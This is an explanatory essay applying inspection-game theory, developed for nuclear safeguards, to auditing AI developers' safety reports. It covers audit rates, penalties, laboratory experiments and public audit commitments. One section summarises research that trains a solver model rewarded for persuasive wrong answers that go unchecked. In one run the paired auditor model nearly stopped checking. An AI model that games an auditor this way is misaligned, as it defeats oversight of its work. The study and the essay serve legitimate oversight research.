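# Inspection games: from nuclear safeguards to auditing AI safety reports

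## Nuclear safeguards, AI safety reports and the inspector's problem

An inspection game is a mathematical model of a situation in which one party, the inspector, checks whether another, the inspectee, follows a rule. The inspectee may gain from breaking the rule and, if it does, will try to hide the violation. The problem is hard because the inspector's resources are usually so limited that it can verify only part of what it would like to (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020, *Inspection Games over Time*). Customs patrols, ticket checks on trains and audits of company accounts all fit this description.

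Researchers developed much of the theory of inspection games for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Companies that build the most capable AI models now publish reports on the dangers of those models, and lawmakers and researchers have begun to ask who should check the reports. An AI inspector would share the IAEA's central difficulty, since it could examine only a few of a company's claims and the company might prefer that it miss the problematic ones.

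### What the IAEA verifies

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states. Every other member promises not to acquire such weapons and concludes a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Under that agreement the state declares its nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors visit its plants to check the declarations. They count items, take their own measurements, and at the end of each accounting period compare the plant's books with a physical inventory, a method called material accountancy.

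The model text for these agreements, which dates from the early 1970s, defines the objective of safeguards as the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". Diversion means moving material from peaceful use into a weapon or to some unknown purpose. A significant quantity is the approximate amount from which someone could make a nuclear explosive. Timeliness depends on the conversion time, which is the IAEA's estimate of how long a state would need to turn a given form of material into the metal parts of a bomb. Avenhaus and Krieger report conversion times from seven days for metallic plutonium to one year for low enriched uranium. An annual visit might therefore be adequate for a store of low enriched uranium but could come fifty-one weeks too late for a store of metallic plutonium.

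The same sentence of the model text names another aim, deterrence of diversion "by the risk of early detection". The two aims call for different information. An analyst who assumes that the state will cheat, and wants to catch it as early as possible, can work out the best inspection plan from technical quantities such as the number of visits and the chance that a visit reveals the diversion. Deterrence depends on what the state wants, so the analyst has to estimate how much the state would gain from an undetected diversion and lose from a detected one. These values, which Avenhaus and Krieger call political parameters, cannot be measured with instruments.

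Checking declarations also reveals little about material that a state never declared, even if inspectors verify every declared kilogram. This limit became plain in 1991, when the IAEA found Iraq in breach of its safeguards agreement. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and short-notice access to undeclared sites. Each state decides whether to accept a protocol, and 144 countries had one in force at the end of 2025.

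### An opponent who plans

In an inspection game, the inspectee has accepted an obligation and chooses whether, where and when to violate it, taking the inspector's likely behaviour into account. Avenhaus and Krieger exclude quality control because defective items don't act strategically, even though a factory inspector also has limited resources and has to sample. They also exclude pure search problems, such as a destroyer hunting a submarine, because the submarine breaks no rule by hiding.

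Suppose a document contains ten claims, one of which is false, and an inspector has time to check two. Assume that a check always exposes a false claim. If the false claim is an honest mistake, equally likely to be anywhere in the document, the inspector has a 20% chance of finding it, however they choose the two claims. But if the author planted it and knows that the inspector always checks the first two, the author can put it seventh, and the chance of detection falls to zero. Choosing the two claims at random restores the 20% chance, because no position is then safer for the author than another.

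A violation here is a deliberate breach, such as a state diverting plutonium or an AI developer knowingly misstating a test result or leaving out a damaging one. Honest errors don't count, such as a plant's scales being slightly off or a developer running bad tests in good faith. The inspector often cannot tell the two apart from the evidence alone, so the theory has to deal with false alarms as well as missed violations.

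Game theorists look for an equilibrium. This is a pair of strategies, one for each side, where neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. If the inspector always checks the first two claims and the author plants a falsehood in the seventh, their strategies are not an equilibrium, because the inspector would do better to check the seventh. If the inspector always checked the seventh instead, the author would move the falsehood. The inspectee's strategy also includes whether to cheat at all, and an inspection scheme works best when the inspectee weighs the risk and decides to stay honest.

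### From the test ban to material accountancy

In 1962 the mathematician Melvin Dresher published what Avenhaus and Krieger consider probably the first genuine inspection game in the open literature. An inspector has a fixed number of checks to use over a larger number of periods, and the inspectee may cheat in one of them. After each period the two sides face a smaller version of the same game, with one fewer period and perhaps one fewer check, so Dresher could solve it by starting from the smallest case and building up. He had arms control in mind, above all a nuclear test ban, under which the inspecting side could investigate only some of the suspicious events. Later in the 1960s, Michael Maschler dropped the assumption that one side's loss is always the other's gain. He also let the inspector announce its strategy in advance and keep to it, which turned out to help the inspector.

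*Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) divides the field's history into phases. From about 1961 to 1968 the test ban dominated, and authors paid more attention to the game than to measurement error. The NPT then made material accountancy the central task from 1968 to about 1985. Every weighing and chemical analysis carries some error, so theorists had to build statistical decision theory into their games. The phase after 1985 included treaties on missiles, conventional forces and chemical weapons, and what the survey calls perceived failures of the NPT system in Iraq and North Korea.

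*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), a chapter of the *Handbook of Game Theory*, is still the standard overview. It starts with an ordinary statistical test, in which an inspector must decide from uncertain data whether something is wrong, and then lets the inspectee manipulate the data. It goes on to solve models of material accountancy and data verification, treats inspections spread over time, and returns to Maschler's idea of an inspector who publicly commits to a strategy.

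It is less clear how much of this work has guided real inspectors. Avenhaus and Krieger sort the models of inspection over time into 36 types, according to the inspector's aim, the treatment of time, how far each side can adapt its plans, and which errors can occur. Researchers have not analysed all of these types. Avenhaus and Krieger write that some give concrete advice, while others treat an idealised problem and have no real application that they know of. Their comment covers nuclear safeguards among other fields, and both have worked on safeguards for years, so it deserves some weight when anyone proposes to use the models in other fields.

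### Safety reports and the people who check them

A safety report is an AI developer's published or filed account of a model's dangerous capabilities, the safeguards around it and the results of tests. Companies often issue one, called a "system card" or "risk report", when they release a model. It typically covers questions such as whether the model could help someone break into computer networks or build a biological weapon. The developer usually chooses the tests, runs most of them and writes up the results. Like a state's declaration to the IAEA, the report therefore comes from the party with the most to gain from a favourable account.

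American states have begun to turn this practice into a duty:

- In California, large developers have had to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, as Tam writes in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe the idea behind the law: companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies have the power to verify what they claim.
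- In New York, the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must then publish a transparency report no later than the day they deploy a new or substantially modified model.
- In Illinois, annual independent compliance audits begin in 2028, by Tam's account.

Several bills before Congress would require independent audits nationally, but none had become law when Tam wrote. California's government recommended further safety legislation on 18 November 2026, including continuing oversight of developers, as Varona (2026) reported in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*.

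Besides the laws, there is an accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with the White House at the end of September 2026. It centres on internal controls and independent audits, as Duball explains in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. On 3 December the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to aim for a board committee to review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes the accord as still nonbinding.

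Of these measures, New York's transparency report is closest to a declaration, and the audits in Illinois and under the accord are closest to inspections, but they match only loosely. A compliance audit may show that a company followed its own procedures without showing that its statements about a model are true. Under the accord, each company also hires its own auditor, whereas a state under safeguards does not hire the IAEA.

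Few outsiders could check the statements today. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, find that most third-party assessments rely on public information and public products, which rarely show the conditions of a test or whether the developer toned down or withheld a bad result. Developers normally grant deeper access under private contracts, and they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. Much of the relevant material is confidential for good reasons and takes expertise to interpret. Qualified auditors are so scarce that Brundage and colleagues list rapid growth in their number among the conditions for their proposal.

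Brundage and colleagues also grade audits on a scale of four assurance levels. Level 1 is the peak of current practice. Only at level 4 could an auditor rule out materially significant deception by the company, and they judge levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. An inspection game assumes that the inspector may face deliberate deception. On this assessment, current AI audits cannot yet exclude a planned violation, whatever rule the auditors use to choose their targets.

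### Has anyone solved the game for AI?

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published model that treats a developer's safety report as the declaration, lets an inspector check a few of its claims, and solves for what both sides should do. Several papers come close in different ways.

The nearest model is in Gan (2026), *Agreements Have a Clock*, where two countries agree to pause advanced AI development and pay to monitor each other. Each country values mutual restraint at 2.5, a secret advance that goes unanswered at 3.2 and a secret advance that the rival discovers in time at 1.0. A 32% chance of timely discovery is then enough to remove the temptation to cheat, because 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 comes to about 2.5, the value of mutual restraint. A country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time, so monitoring can deter cheating even when it is unlikely to discover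 it in time. Gan cites the safeguards literature and solves the game fully, but the payoffs are illustrative, and the violation is a hidden research programme in a model that includes no reports.

Other papers do make an AI developer or operator the inspectee, but the auditor inspects something narrower. In *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (2026), an auditor publishes statistics about a system, with noise added to protect the people in the data, and the developer adapts to what the auditor can see. In *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026), an auditor chooses how intensively to check whether an operator has removed people's data from a trained model; the equations are too tangled for the equilibrium to have a closed formula. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), the inspectee is an AI model, and an auditor can spend resources to check its work.

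*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) contains the example that looks most like spot checks on a report. An auditor inspects 8 of a firm's 20 data-protection controls and recognises a deficient one with probability 0.8. One audit therefore catches a given deficiency with probability 0.8 × 8/20 = 0.32, and three annual audits catch it with probability 1 − 0.68³, about 0.69. The paper introduces this as an inspection game in which the firm decides how many controls to leave deficient, but the formula does not include that decision. The three-year calculation also assumes that the deficiency stays in the same control while the auditor draws a new sample each year, which fits a firm that neglects its controls better than one that conceals deficiencies.

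Apart from these models, the link between safeguards and AI is mostly an argument by analogy. The IAEA is the most frequently cited model for international AI governance, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) treats its on-site inspections as the closest precedent for visits to AI developers. Such proposals mainly borrow the IAEA's system of declarations, inspectors and rights of access. They seldom use the mathematics of inspection games, which would require specifying what the developer gains from a false claim and how reliably a check would expose it.

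The analogy between nuclear safeguards and AI audits is weakest in measurement. IAEA inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of fissile material, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* finds no equivalent for the capabilities of an AI model. An inspector can weigh plutonium without knowing how to build a reactor, whereas the paper argues that verifying what a model can do takes abilities comparable to the model's. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* makes a milder claim, that the shift from physical materials to software and computing resources calls for inspectors with specialised expertise. If the stronger claim is right, an inspector of AI models may have a low chance of exposing a false statement even after choosing the right one to check.

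## The basic inspection game and why both sides randomise

In the simplest inspection game, each side makes one decision without knowing what the other has chosen. A developer that files a safety report either complies, by reporting honestly, or commits a violation. The inspector either audits the report or does not.

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, measures the payoffs from a zero point at which the inspectee behaves honestly. The inspectee gains d from an undetected violation and loses b from a detected one. The inspector loses c from an undetected violation and a smaller amount, a, from a detected one. Even a caught violation counts as a loss, because the inspector's main aim is to prevent violations. Avenhaus leaves the cost of inspecting out of this version. Once each audit costs the inspector w, and assuming for now that an audit always exposes a violation, the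 game has four outcomes:

| | Developer complies | Developer violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector audits | Inspector −w, developer 0 | Inspector −w − a, developer −b |
| Inspector does not audit | Inspector 0, developer 0 | Inspector −c, developer d |

Suppose that d = 1, b = 2, w = 0.2, a = 0.5 and c = 1.5. If the inspector audits every report, the developer would lose 2 by violating, so it complies. The inspector then loses 0.2 per report by auditing honest reports, and would do better to stop. But once the audits stop, the developer gains 1 by violating. If it does, the inspector would do better to audit again, because it would lose 0.7 instead of 1.5. Whatever fixed choices the two sides make, one of them has a reason to switch.

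The circle holds only if w is smaller than c − a, so that an audit is worth its cost when the inspector expects a violation. If an audit cost more than it saved, the inspector would never audit and the developer would always violate.

### Solving for the two rates

An equilibrium therefore needs both sides to use mixed strategies. Let the inspector audit with probability p, and let an audit expose a violation with probability 1−β. A violation then comes to light with probability p(1−β), which turns a gain of d into a loss of b. On average the developer gets d − p(1−β)(b + d) from violating and 0 from complying. The two are equal when

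p = d / ((1−β)(b + d)).

The developer violates every time if the inspector audits less often than a threshold rate, and always complies if the inspector audits more often, in which case the audits are wasted.

The inspector makes a similar comparison. Let q be the probability that the developer violates. An audit costs w, and with probability q(1−β) it reduces the inspector's loss from c to a. The cost and the expected saving are equal when

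q = w / ((1−β)(c − a)).

With perfect detection, the developer violates with probability w/(c − a). In the example, the inspector audits 1/(2 + 1) = 33% of reports and the developer violates 0.2/(1.5 − 0.5) = 20% of the time. About 13% of reports contain an undetected violation.

When the inspector audits a third of reports, the developer expects a payoff of 0 whether it violates or complies, so it has no reason of its own to prefer a 20% violation rate to any other. But 20% is the only rate at which the inspector is willing to audit some reports and skip others. No developer has to choose at random, because the 20% can describe many developers in the same position, one in five of whom violate, or the inspector's uncertainty about a single developer.

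Worse detection raises both the audit rate and the violation rate. If audits expose only half of violations, the inspector has to audit 67% of reports to keep the developer indifferent, and the developer violates 40% of the time. Because the audit probability p cannot exceed 1, audits can remove the gain from cheating only if the detection probability 1−β is at least d/(b + d). Avenhaus states this as a deterrence condition on β, the chance of missing a violation, which must be smaller than 1/(1 + d/b). With d = 1 and b = 2, audits have to expose more than a third of violations. If they expose only 30%, the developer still expects to gain 0.1 by violating, even when the inspector audits every report.

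In Avenhaus's version, meeting the condition is enough to produce honest behaviour because inspections cost the inspector nothing. The inspector has no reason to stop checking, so the circle doesn't start. When audits cost something, the same condition only means that a high enough audit rate would deter cheating, and the inspector must still be willing to maintain that rate.

Avenhaus also reports that arms-control officials and political scientists dislike models in which a state that has just ratified a treaty might cheat on it. He answers that showing that honesty is an equilibrium requires working out what the state would get by cheating. A model that assumed honesty couldn't explain why an inspectee stays honest, or how much checking that takes.

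### The paradox of penalties

Suppose lawmakers raise the developer's loss from a detected violation from 2 to 5. The equilibrium audit rate falls from 33% to 1/(5 + 1), or 17%. The violation rate stays at 20%, because b does not appear in the formula for q.

This happens because the inspector reacts as well. If it kept auditing a third of reports after the increase, the developer would lose 1 on average from a violation and would stop violating. The inspector would then find nothing and cut back its audits until, at a rate of 17%, the developer again broke even on a violation. The inspector spends half as much on audits but catches fewer violations, so the share of reports with an undetected violation rises from 13% to 17%. In this example the extra loss exactly cancels the saving, and neither side ends up better off on average.

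Game theorists call this the paradox of penalties, and it contradicts the usual economic account of crime. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, trace that account to Gary Becker, who in 1968 modelled a criminal weighing the gain from a crime against the chance and cost of punishment. Becker's criminal faces a fixed chance of detection, so a heavier punishment means less crime. In the inspection game, an inspector sets the chance of detection in response to how much crime there is. Rauhut and Junker note that field studies disagree on whether punishment deters crime, and they offer the game as one possible explanation.

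By the same logic, a regulator who wants fewer violations should change the inspector's payoffs. If the cost of an audit falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the violation rate falls from 20% to 10%, while the audit rate stays at 33%.

The paradox depends on the inspector being free to adjust its audit rate. Suppose it has staff to audit only 25% of reports. With a penalty of b = 2, a violation earns the developer 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0.25 on average, so every developer violates and the inspector audits as many reports as it can. With b = 5, an audit rate of 17% is enough to remove the gain from violating, and violations fall from 100% to 20%. Raising the penalty further doesn't reduce violations any more. Qualified AI auditors are scarce, so the first increases in penalties for false safety reports could greatly reduce violations even if later ones don't. The result also changes if the inspector can commit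 publicly to an audit rate and keep to it when violations become rare.

The violation rate changes again when the inspector collects the fine. A caught violation costs the inspector a − b instead of a, and the violation rate becomes w/(c − a + b). If a caught developer loses only a fine of 2, violations fall from 20% to 6.7%, and with a fine of 5 they fall to 3.3%. The inspector gains more from each violation it finds, so it is willing to audit even when violations are rare. In their simplest example, Kolokoltsov and Yang (2015), in *Inspection games in a mean field setting*, also let the inspector profit from a catch. The inspector gains 1 by catching a violation, loses 2 by missing one and loses 1 by inspecting an honest party. The inspectee gains 2 if it gets away with a violation and loses 1 if it is caught. In equilibrium, the inspection rate is two-thirds and the violation rate is one-quarter.

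### Ticket inspectors in Munich

Avenhaus applies the game to a case in which the inspector does keep the fines. In July 1997 the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported a complaint by Munich's city treasurer that ticket inspectors on the city's public transport brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus asked how often the transport association should check tickets.

A passenger who travels without a ticket and escapes saves the fare, so d is the fare. One who is caught pays the fine instead of the fare, so b is the fine minus the fare. Adding the two gives b + d = the fine, and the formula for the audit rate becomes

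control rate = fare / fine.

The association loses the fare when a dodger escapes, and when it catches one it gains the fine less the fare. The difference between those outcomes, c − a, is again the fine, so

violation rate = cost of one check / fine.

For illustration, suppose the fare is 3 marks, the fine is 60 marks and each check costs 1.50 marks. The association should then check 5% of passengers, and 2.5% of passengers will travel without a ticket. At this equilibrium rate of fare dodging, an average check brings in 60 × 0.025 = 1.50 marks, so the fines cover the cost of the inspectors however many passengers they check.

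The model only partly fitted what happened in Munich. Avenhaus writes that the Munich figures approximately satisfied the formula for the control rate, though he doesn't print them. Fines covered only about half the cost of the inspectors, whereas the model predicted they would cover all of it. The share of checked passengers who were fined was therefore about half what the model implies.

Avenhaus gives two reasons. The checks were not purely random, because habitual dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could start work. The inspectors also didn't take enough account of differences in how often, when and for how long passengers travel. In related work on arms control, inspectors who face several kinds of target do best to put more effort where a violation is more profitable, and violations concentrate there too. Avenhaus also finds that including passengers who forget to carry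 their monthly ticket hardly changes the results.

Another possible explanation is that the association checked slightly more often than the rate given by the formula, at which dodging just breaks even, and passengers knew it. Most would then buy tickets, and the inspectors would collect few fines. The treasurer's calculation would show a loss because it leaves out the fares that people paid for fear of a check. An AI inspector would face the same problem if a legislature judged it by the number of violations it found.

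### What people do in the laboratory

Rauhut and Junker tested the paradox with 196 participants at the University of Leipzig, who first earned money in a knowledge quiz. Half then played as inspectees and half as inspectors for 30 rounds, with a computer forming new groups of two inspectees and two inspectors each round. Each inspectee could steal from the other, gaining 5 points while the victim lost 10. Each inspector watched one inspectee and could pay 5 points to uncover that person's choice, earning 10 points if it was a theft.

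A thief who was caught kept the 5 points from the theft but paid 6 points in the low-punishment rounds and 25 in the high-punishment rounds, so in the notation above, d is 5 and b is 1 or 20. The equilibrium inspection rate is 5/6, or 83%, under low punishment and 5/25, or 20%, under high punishment. The theft rate should be 5/10, or 50%, in both. Half the sessions began with 15 rounds of low punishment and half with 15 rounds of high punishment. The observed ranges below cover the middle half of the round-by-round averages.

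| Rounds | Theft, predicted | Theft, observed | Inspection, predicted | Inspection, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low punishment, played first | 50% | 54–66% | 83% | 48–56% |
| Low punishment, played second | 50% | 64–72% | 83% | 54–64% |
| High punishment, played first | 50% | 44–52% | 20% | 42–56% |
| High punishment, played second | 50% | 33–46% | 20% | 31–40% |

Inspectors cut back when punishment rose, but by far less than the theory predicts. In *Crime and Punishment*, an earlier analysis of the experiment, Rauhut (2006) estimated that high punishment reduced inspections by 15 percentage points, compared with the 63 implied by the equilibrium. It also reduced theft by 21 points, although the equilibrium implies no change.

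The fall in theft makes sense given how often inspectors checked. Under low punishment they checked about 55% of the time, so a theft earned 5 − 0.55 × 6 = 1.7 points on average. Under high punishment they still checked about 40% of the time, so a theft lost 5 points on average, because they had not fully adjusted to the change. Even so, a third to a half of inspectees went on stealing under high punishment. Inspectors, in turn, checked too little under low punishment. Inspecting raises an inspector's average score whenever more than half of inspectees steal, and more than half did, but inspectors checked only about half the time.

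Rauhut and Junker simulated players who learn from experience but decide partly at random. With no randomness, the simulated averages matched the equilibrium, though the rates swung widely around it. With about 50% randomness, the simulated results resembled the human ones. They conclude that punishment deters because people are imperfect strategists. The simulation is weaker evidence than the experiment, since they chose the level of randomness that fitted the human results and acknowledge that the outcome depends on the kind of randomness they assumed. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, found from the same kind of data that people learn slowly in inspection games, which suggests that 30 rounds may have been too few for behaviour to settle.

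The incentives were also small. A successful inspection earned the inspector a net 5 points, worth ten euro cents. A public agency might react more sharply to a run of clean audits if it has to defend its budget, or more slowly if it sets its audit plan once a year.

The theory also predicts that a larger reward for catching a violation will reduce violations and leave the inspection rate unchanged. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, tested this with 200 participants. Stronger incentives for inspectors reduced theft, as predicted, but also increased inspections. In both experiments people responded to their own payoffs as well as their opponents', whereas in the equilibrium each side's rate depends only on the other side's payoffs.

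Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014), in *Encouraging Compliance*, compared fines for people who break a standard with bonuses for people who meet it. Standard theory predicts that fines will deter violations and bonuses will encourage violations. The second prediction follows from the inspector's side of the game if the inspector pays a bonus whenever an audit finds compliance. Auditing someone who complied then costs more, so the inspector needs to expect more violations before an audit is worthwhile. In the earlier example, a bonus of 0.3 would raise violations from 20% to 38%. The experiment confirmed that fines deter violations.

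The laboratory results give a regulator more reason than the equilibrium does to expect penalties to work. But inspectors inspected less once punishment rose, so the results don't show that the paradox is harmless.

### Training two AI models as inspectee and inspector

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, a Princeton University paper, uses the same game to train AI models. One model, the solver, is the inspectee and answers a question. Another, the auditor, can accept a penalty to have the answer checked. The solver gets extra reward for a persuasive bad answer if nobody checks it.

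The equilibrium audit rate is the solver's extra gain from a bad answer divided by the gap in reward between passing and failing an audit. This has the same form as d/(b + d). The share of bad answers is (w + e)/(R + e), where w is the cost of an audit, e is the auditor's loss from a false alarm and R is its reward for catching a bad answer. When e = 0, this reduces to w/R, the counterpart of w/(c − a). A larger penalty for the solver therefore lowers the audit rate but does not change the share of bad answers. The paper calls this the paradox of penalties and does not present the formula as new.

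The paper's new contribution concerns inspection games between models that learn gradually. It argues that training will not in general settle at the mixed equilibrium. Its method keeps changing the rewards so that the solver still faces a penalty and the auditor still has a reason to check.

The researchers tested this on programming problems with two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small openly available model. One copy, the solver, either wrote a Python program or declined. The other, the auditor, saw the program and either wrote one test meant to expose a bug or declined. Over 80 rounds of training, an algorithm chose among eight sets of rewards, favouring those that had recently worked best on problems held out from training. The share of samples in which the solver gave a wrong program fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. With fixed rewards, or with the solver trained alone, the share ended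 between 59.8% and 62.2%.

In one of the runs with fixed rewards, the inspector's side of the game broke down, and midway through training the auditor was declining to test 99.7% of the time. The paper attributes this to rewards that gave the auditor too little reason to keep checking once correct programs became common. That may be only part of the explanation, since the solver in this run still gave wrong programs in 59.8% of held-out samples at the end. The auditor also lost 2 points for an unusable test and gained only 1 for catching a wrong program, so declining was the safe choice for a model that often wrote bad tests.

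The improvement carried over less well to LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems. The adaptively trained solver gave wrong programs on 56.75% of 400 tasks, compared with 84% for one of the fixed-reward solvers, but it also solved fewer tasks because it declined far more often. It mostly declined tasks it would have failed. When the researchers forced it to answer the tasks it had declined, 99% of its programs were wrong, compared with 85% when they forced it to answer every task.

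The experiment is weak evidence about companies. It used a single training run for each main method, and the paper describes the work as an initial testbed. Running a program against known tests shows clearly whether it works, but few claims in a safety report can be checked so clearly. The solver's programs were mostly wrong because it lacked the ability to write correct ones, whereas a violation in an inspection game is deliberate. The researchers also set both sides' payoffs and could change them after every round, while a regulator can change a developer's penalties only slowly and has little influence over what the developer gains from a false claim.

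Finally, the experiment treated declining to answer as nearly harmless, and much of the improvement came from declining. But a developer that left an awkward test result out of its safety report would be committing a violation.

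## Committing in public to an audit rule

In the basic game, neither side knows the other's choice when it makes its own, and a fifth of reports contain a violation. In Michael Maschler's version, the inspector first announces an audit probability and cannot go back on it, and the inspectee then decides whether to comply. Game theorists call this inspector leadership. It is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds. Von Stengel (2016) points out in *Recursive Inspection Games* that only the inspector can lead, because an inspectee with a duty to obey the rule cannot openly declare that it will break it.

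Maschler's inspector announces the audit rate it would have used anyway, which is one-third in the running example. In that example, the inspector loses 0.2 for an audit, 0.5 for a caught violation and 1.5 for an uncaught one.

Without an announcement, 20% of developers violate. An inspector who skips a report then loses 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3 on average, and one who audits it loses 0.2 on the audit itself plus 0.2 × 0.5 on violations, which is also 0.3. With the announcement, every developer complies, and the inspector loses only 0.2/3, or about 0.07, from auditing a third of the reports. The developer expects a payoff of 0 in both cases, so the announcement helps the inspector without hurting the developer.

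### Why an indifferent developer complies

At an audit rate of exactly one-third, the developer is still indifferent between complying and violating. Maschler assumed that an indifferent inspectee would choose the action the inspector prefers. He added that the inspector could do almost as well without this assumption by announcing a slightly higher rate. At 34%, the developer would lose 0.02 on average by violating, so it complies, and the inspector loses 0.068 per report instead of 0.067.

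Von Stengel turns this remark into an argument about equilibrium. If indifferent developers sometimes violated at an audit rate of one-third, the inspector would do better with a slightly higher rate, and better still with a rate slightly closer to one-third, so no rate would be best. The inspector therefore has a best choice only if developers always comply at exactly one-third.

| Inspector's rule | Developer's average gain from violating | Share of reports with a violation | Inspector's payoff per report |
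|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment, audits 33% on average | 0 | 20% | −0.30 |
| Commits to 30% | 0.1 | 100% | −1.26 |
| Commits to 33.3% | 0 | 0% | −0.07 |
| Commits to 40% | −0.2 | 0% | −0.08 |
| Commits to 100% | −2 | 0% | −0.20 |

In this model, an audit rate slightly too low is disastrous, while one slightly too high adds little to the inspector's loss. Even committing to audit every report is better for the inspector than not committing. This holds for any values in the basic game with perfect detection, because without commitment the inspector loses wc/(c − a) per report, which is always more than the cost w of one audit.

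Real inspectees probably don't switch abruptly from cheating to complying at the break-even inspection rate. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, moved laboratory participants between two groups with different inspection probabilities and fines, based on their past compliance. Compliance changed less sharply than the theory predicted. An inspector therefore has good reason to announce a rate well above the break-even point, especially when it can only guess what a developer would gain from a false claim.

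Commitment also removes the paradox of penalties. If the developer's loss from a detected violation rises from 2 to 5, the inspector can announce an audit probability of 17% instead of 33%. Violations stay at zero and the cost of auditing falls by half.

### Public odds and a secret draw

An inspector can announce the probability of an inspection without revealing its date or target. Von Stengel imagines deciding whether to inspect by spinning a roulette wheel whose odds anyone can verify. The wheel is spun at the same moment as the inspectee makes its own choice, so the inspectee knows the odds but not the result.

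For a safety report, this means the draw has to happen after the developer files, or its result has to stay secret until then. If the results were announced earlier, developers would know which two-thirds of the reports had not been drawn, and a developer whose report was among them would gain 1 by violating.

Nuclear inspectors already work partly in this way. Avenhaus and Okada (1992) write in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* that various international safeguards systems use the leadership principle. In their model, the inspector announces its test procedure, which determines which measurements will raise an alarm, while in Maschler's game it announces the odds of an inspection. In both games, the inspectee knows the rule when it decides whether to comply.

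### The temptation to stop

If developers believe the announcement and all comply, the inspector would save money by quietly stopping its audits, as in the basic game. Developers can foresee this, so they have no reason to believe the promise unless something holds the inspector to it. Otherwise, the game returns to the equilibrium in which a fifth of them violate.

A single developer would also struggle to tell whether the inspector had stopped auditing. At an audit rate of one-third, a developer has a 13% chance of filing five reports in a row without an audit, and a 1.7% chance of filing ten, which would take five years at two reports a year.

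*Relational Enforcement*, a discussion paper by Wagner and Knoepfle (2021), examines this difficulty in a purely theoretical model. A firm puts effort into meeting a standard. Shocks arrive at random moments, and the firm's effort when one arrives affects whether it is compliant until the next. The inspector can observe compliance only by paying for an inspection, but the firm also reports on itself. It pays fines, up to a limit, when it reports a breach or an inspection finds one.

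Wagner and Knoepfle find that an inspector without commitment power can still obtain full effort and honest reports, which is impossible in the basic game. This works because a breach lasts, so a later inspection can reveal earlier neglect, and because the two sides deal with each other indefinitely. If an expected inspection doesn't take place, the firm stops making an effort because it concludes that the inspector has given up. The inspector keeps inspecting to prevent this.

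A public audit rule works best when the firm knows the inspection dates, because it then notices a missed inspection at once. If inspections are random, the firm can't tell whether one was skipped or none was due. Wagner and Knoepfle prove that an inspector without commitment power gains nothing from randomising.

An inspector who can commit does better with random inspections. A firm that knows the date can neglect the standard just after one visit and hope to recover before the next, but a random inspection could come at any time. Suppose that effort costs the firm 1 a year and always keeps it compliant, and that the largest penalty is worth 40. Suppose also that a shock arrives every two years on average and the discount rate is 5%. By the paper's formulas, an inspector who can't commit has to inspect every 4.2 years, while one who can has to inspect only about once every 16 years. The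 total cost, discounted to the present, falls from 4.3 inspections to 1.2. The saving depends on the assumed values, which are invented.

The model only partly fits safety reports. A false statement stays in the filed document, so an audit a year later could still expose it if the developer had to keep its test records. By then, however, the developer may already have released its AI model and benefited from the false statement. The firm in the model can also fall out of compliance by bad luck, while a violation in a safety report is deliberate.

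Developers may also doubt that the inspector can keep its promise. In Lukyanov (2025), *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap*, a firm does not know whether its inspector is working normally or can audit only rarely. Each period without an audit makes limited capacity more likely. Suppose developers think there is a 90% chance that an agency has enough staff to audit 45% of reports, and a 10% chance that it can audit only 5%. They expect an audit rate of 41% and comply. After three reports without an audit, a developer that updates its beliefs correctly expects a rate of 30%. This is below the break-even point, so the developer violates if it looks only one report ahead. A fully staffed agency would pass over the same developer three times in a row about 17% of the time.

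Lukyanov calls this a capacity trap, because the firm violates even though a working inspector is trying as hard as it can. In the example, a single clean audit would raise the developer's expectation to about 43%. Lukyanov's theorem covers particular histories and does not show that firms will usually end up in the trap. If firms care a lot about the future, the silence the theorem requires can be extremely long.

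There is little laboratory evidence on commitment. *Regulation of Pollution in the Laboratory* (Cochard, Le Gallo and Franckx, 2015) studies an agency that may announce high inspection probabilities and then secretly inspect less often to save money. The experiment compared ordinary random inspections with a policy under which the agency could measure overall pollution before deciding whether to inspect individual polluters. The preliminary measurement increased efficiency, but by less than expected when the agency could not commit. Polluters reacted differently to the lack of commitment under the two policies, which suggests that the harm from an unreliable announcement may depend on the inspection policy.

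### What could bind an AI inspector

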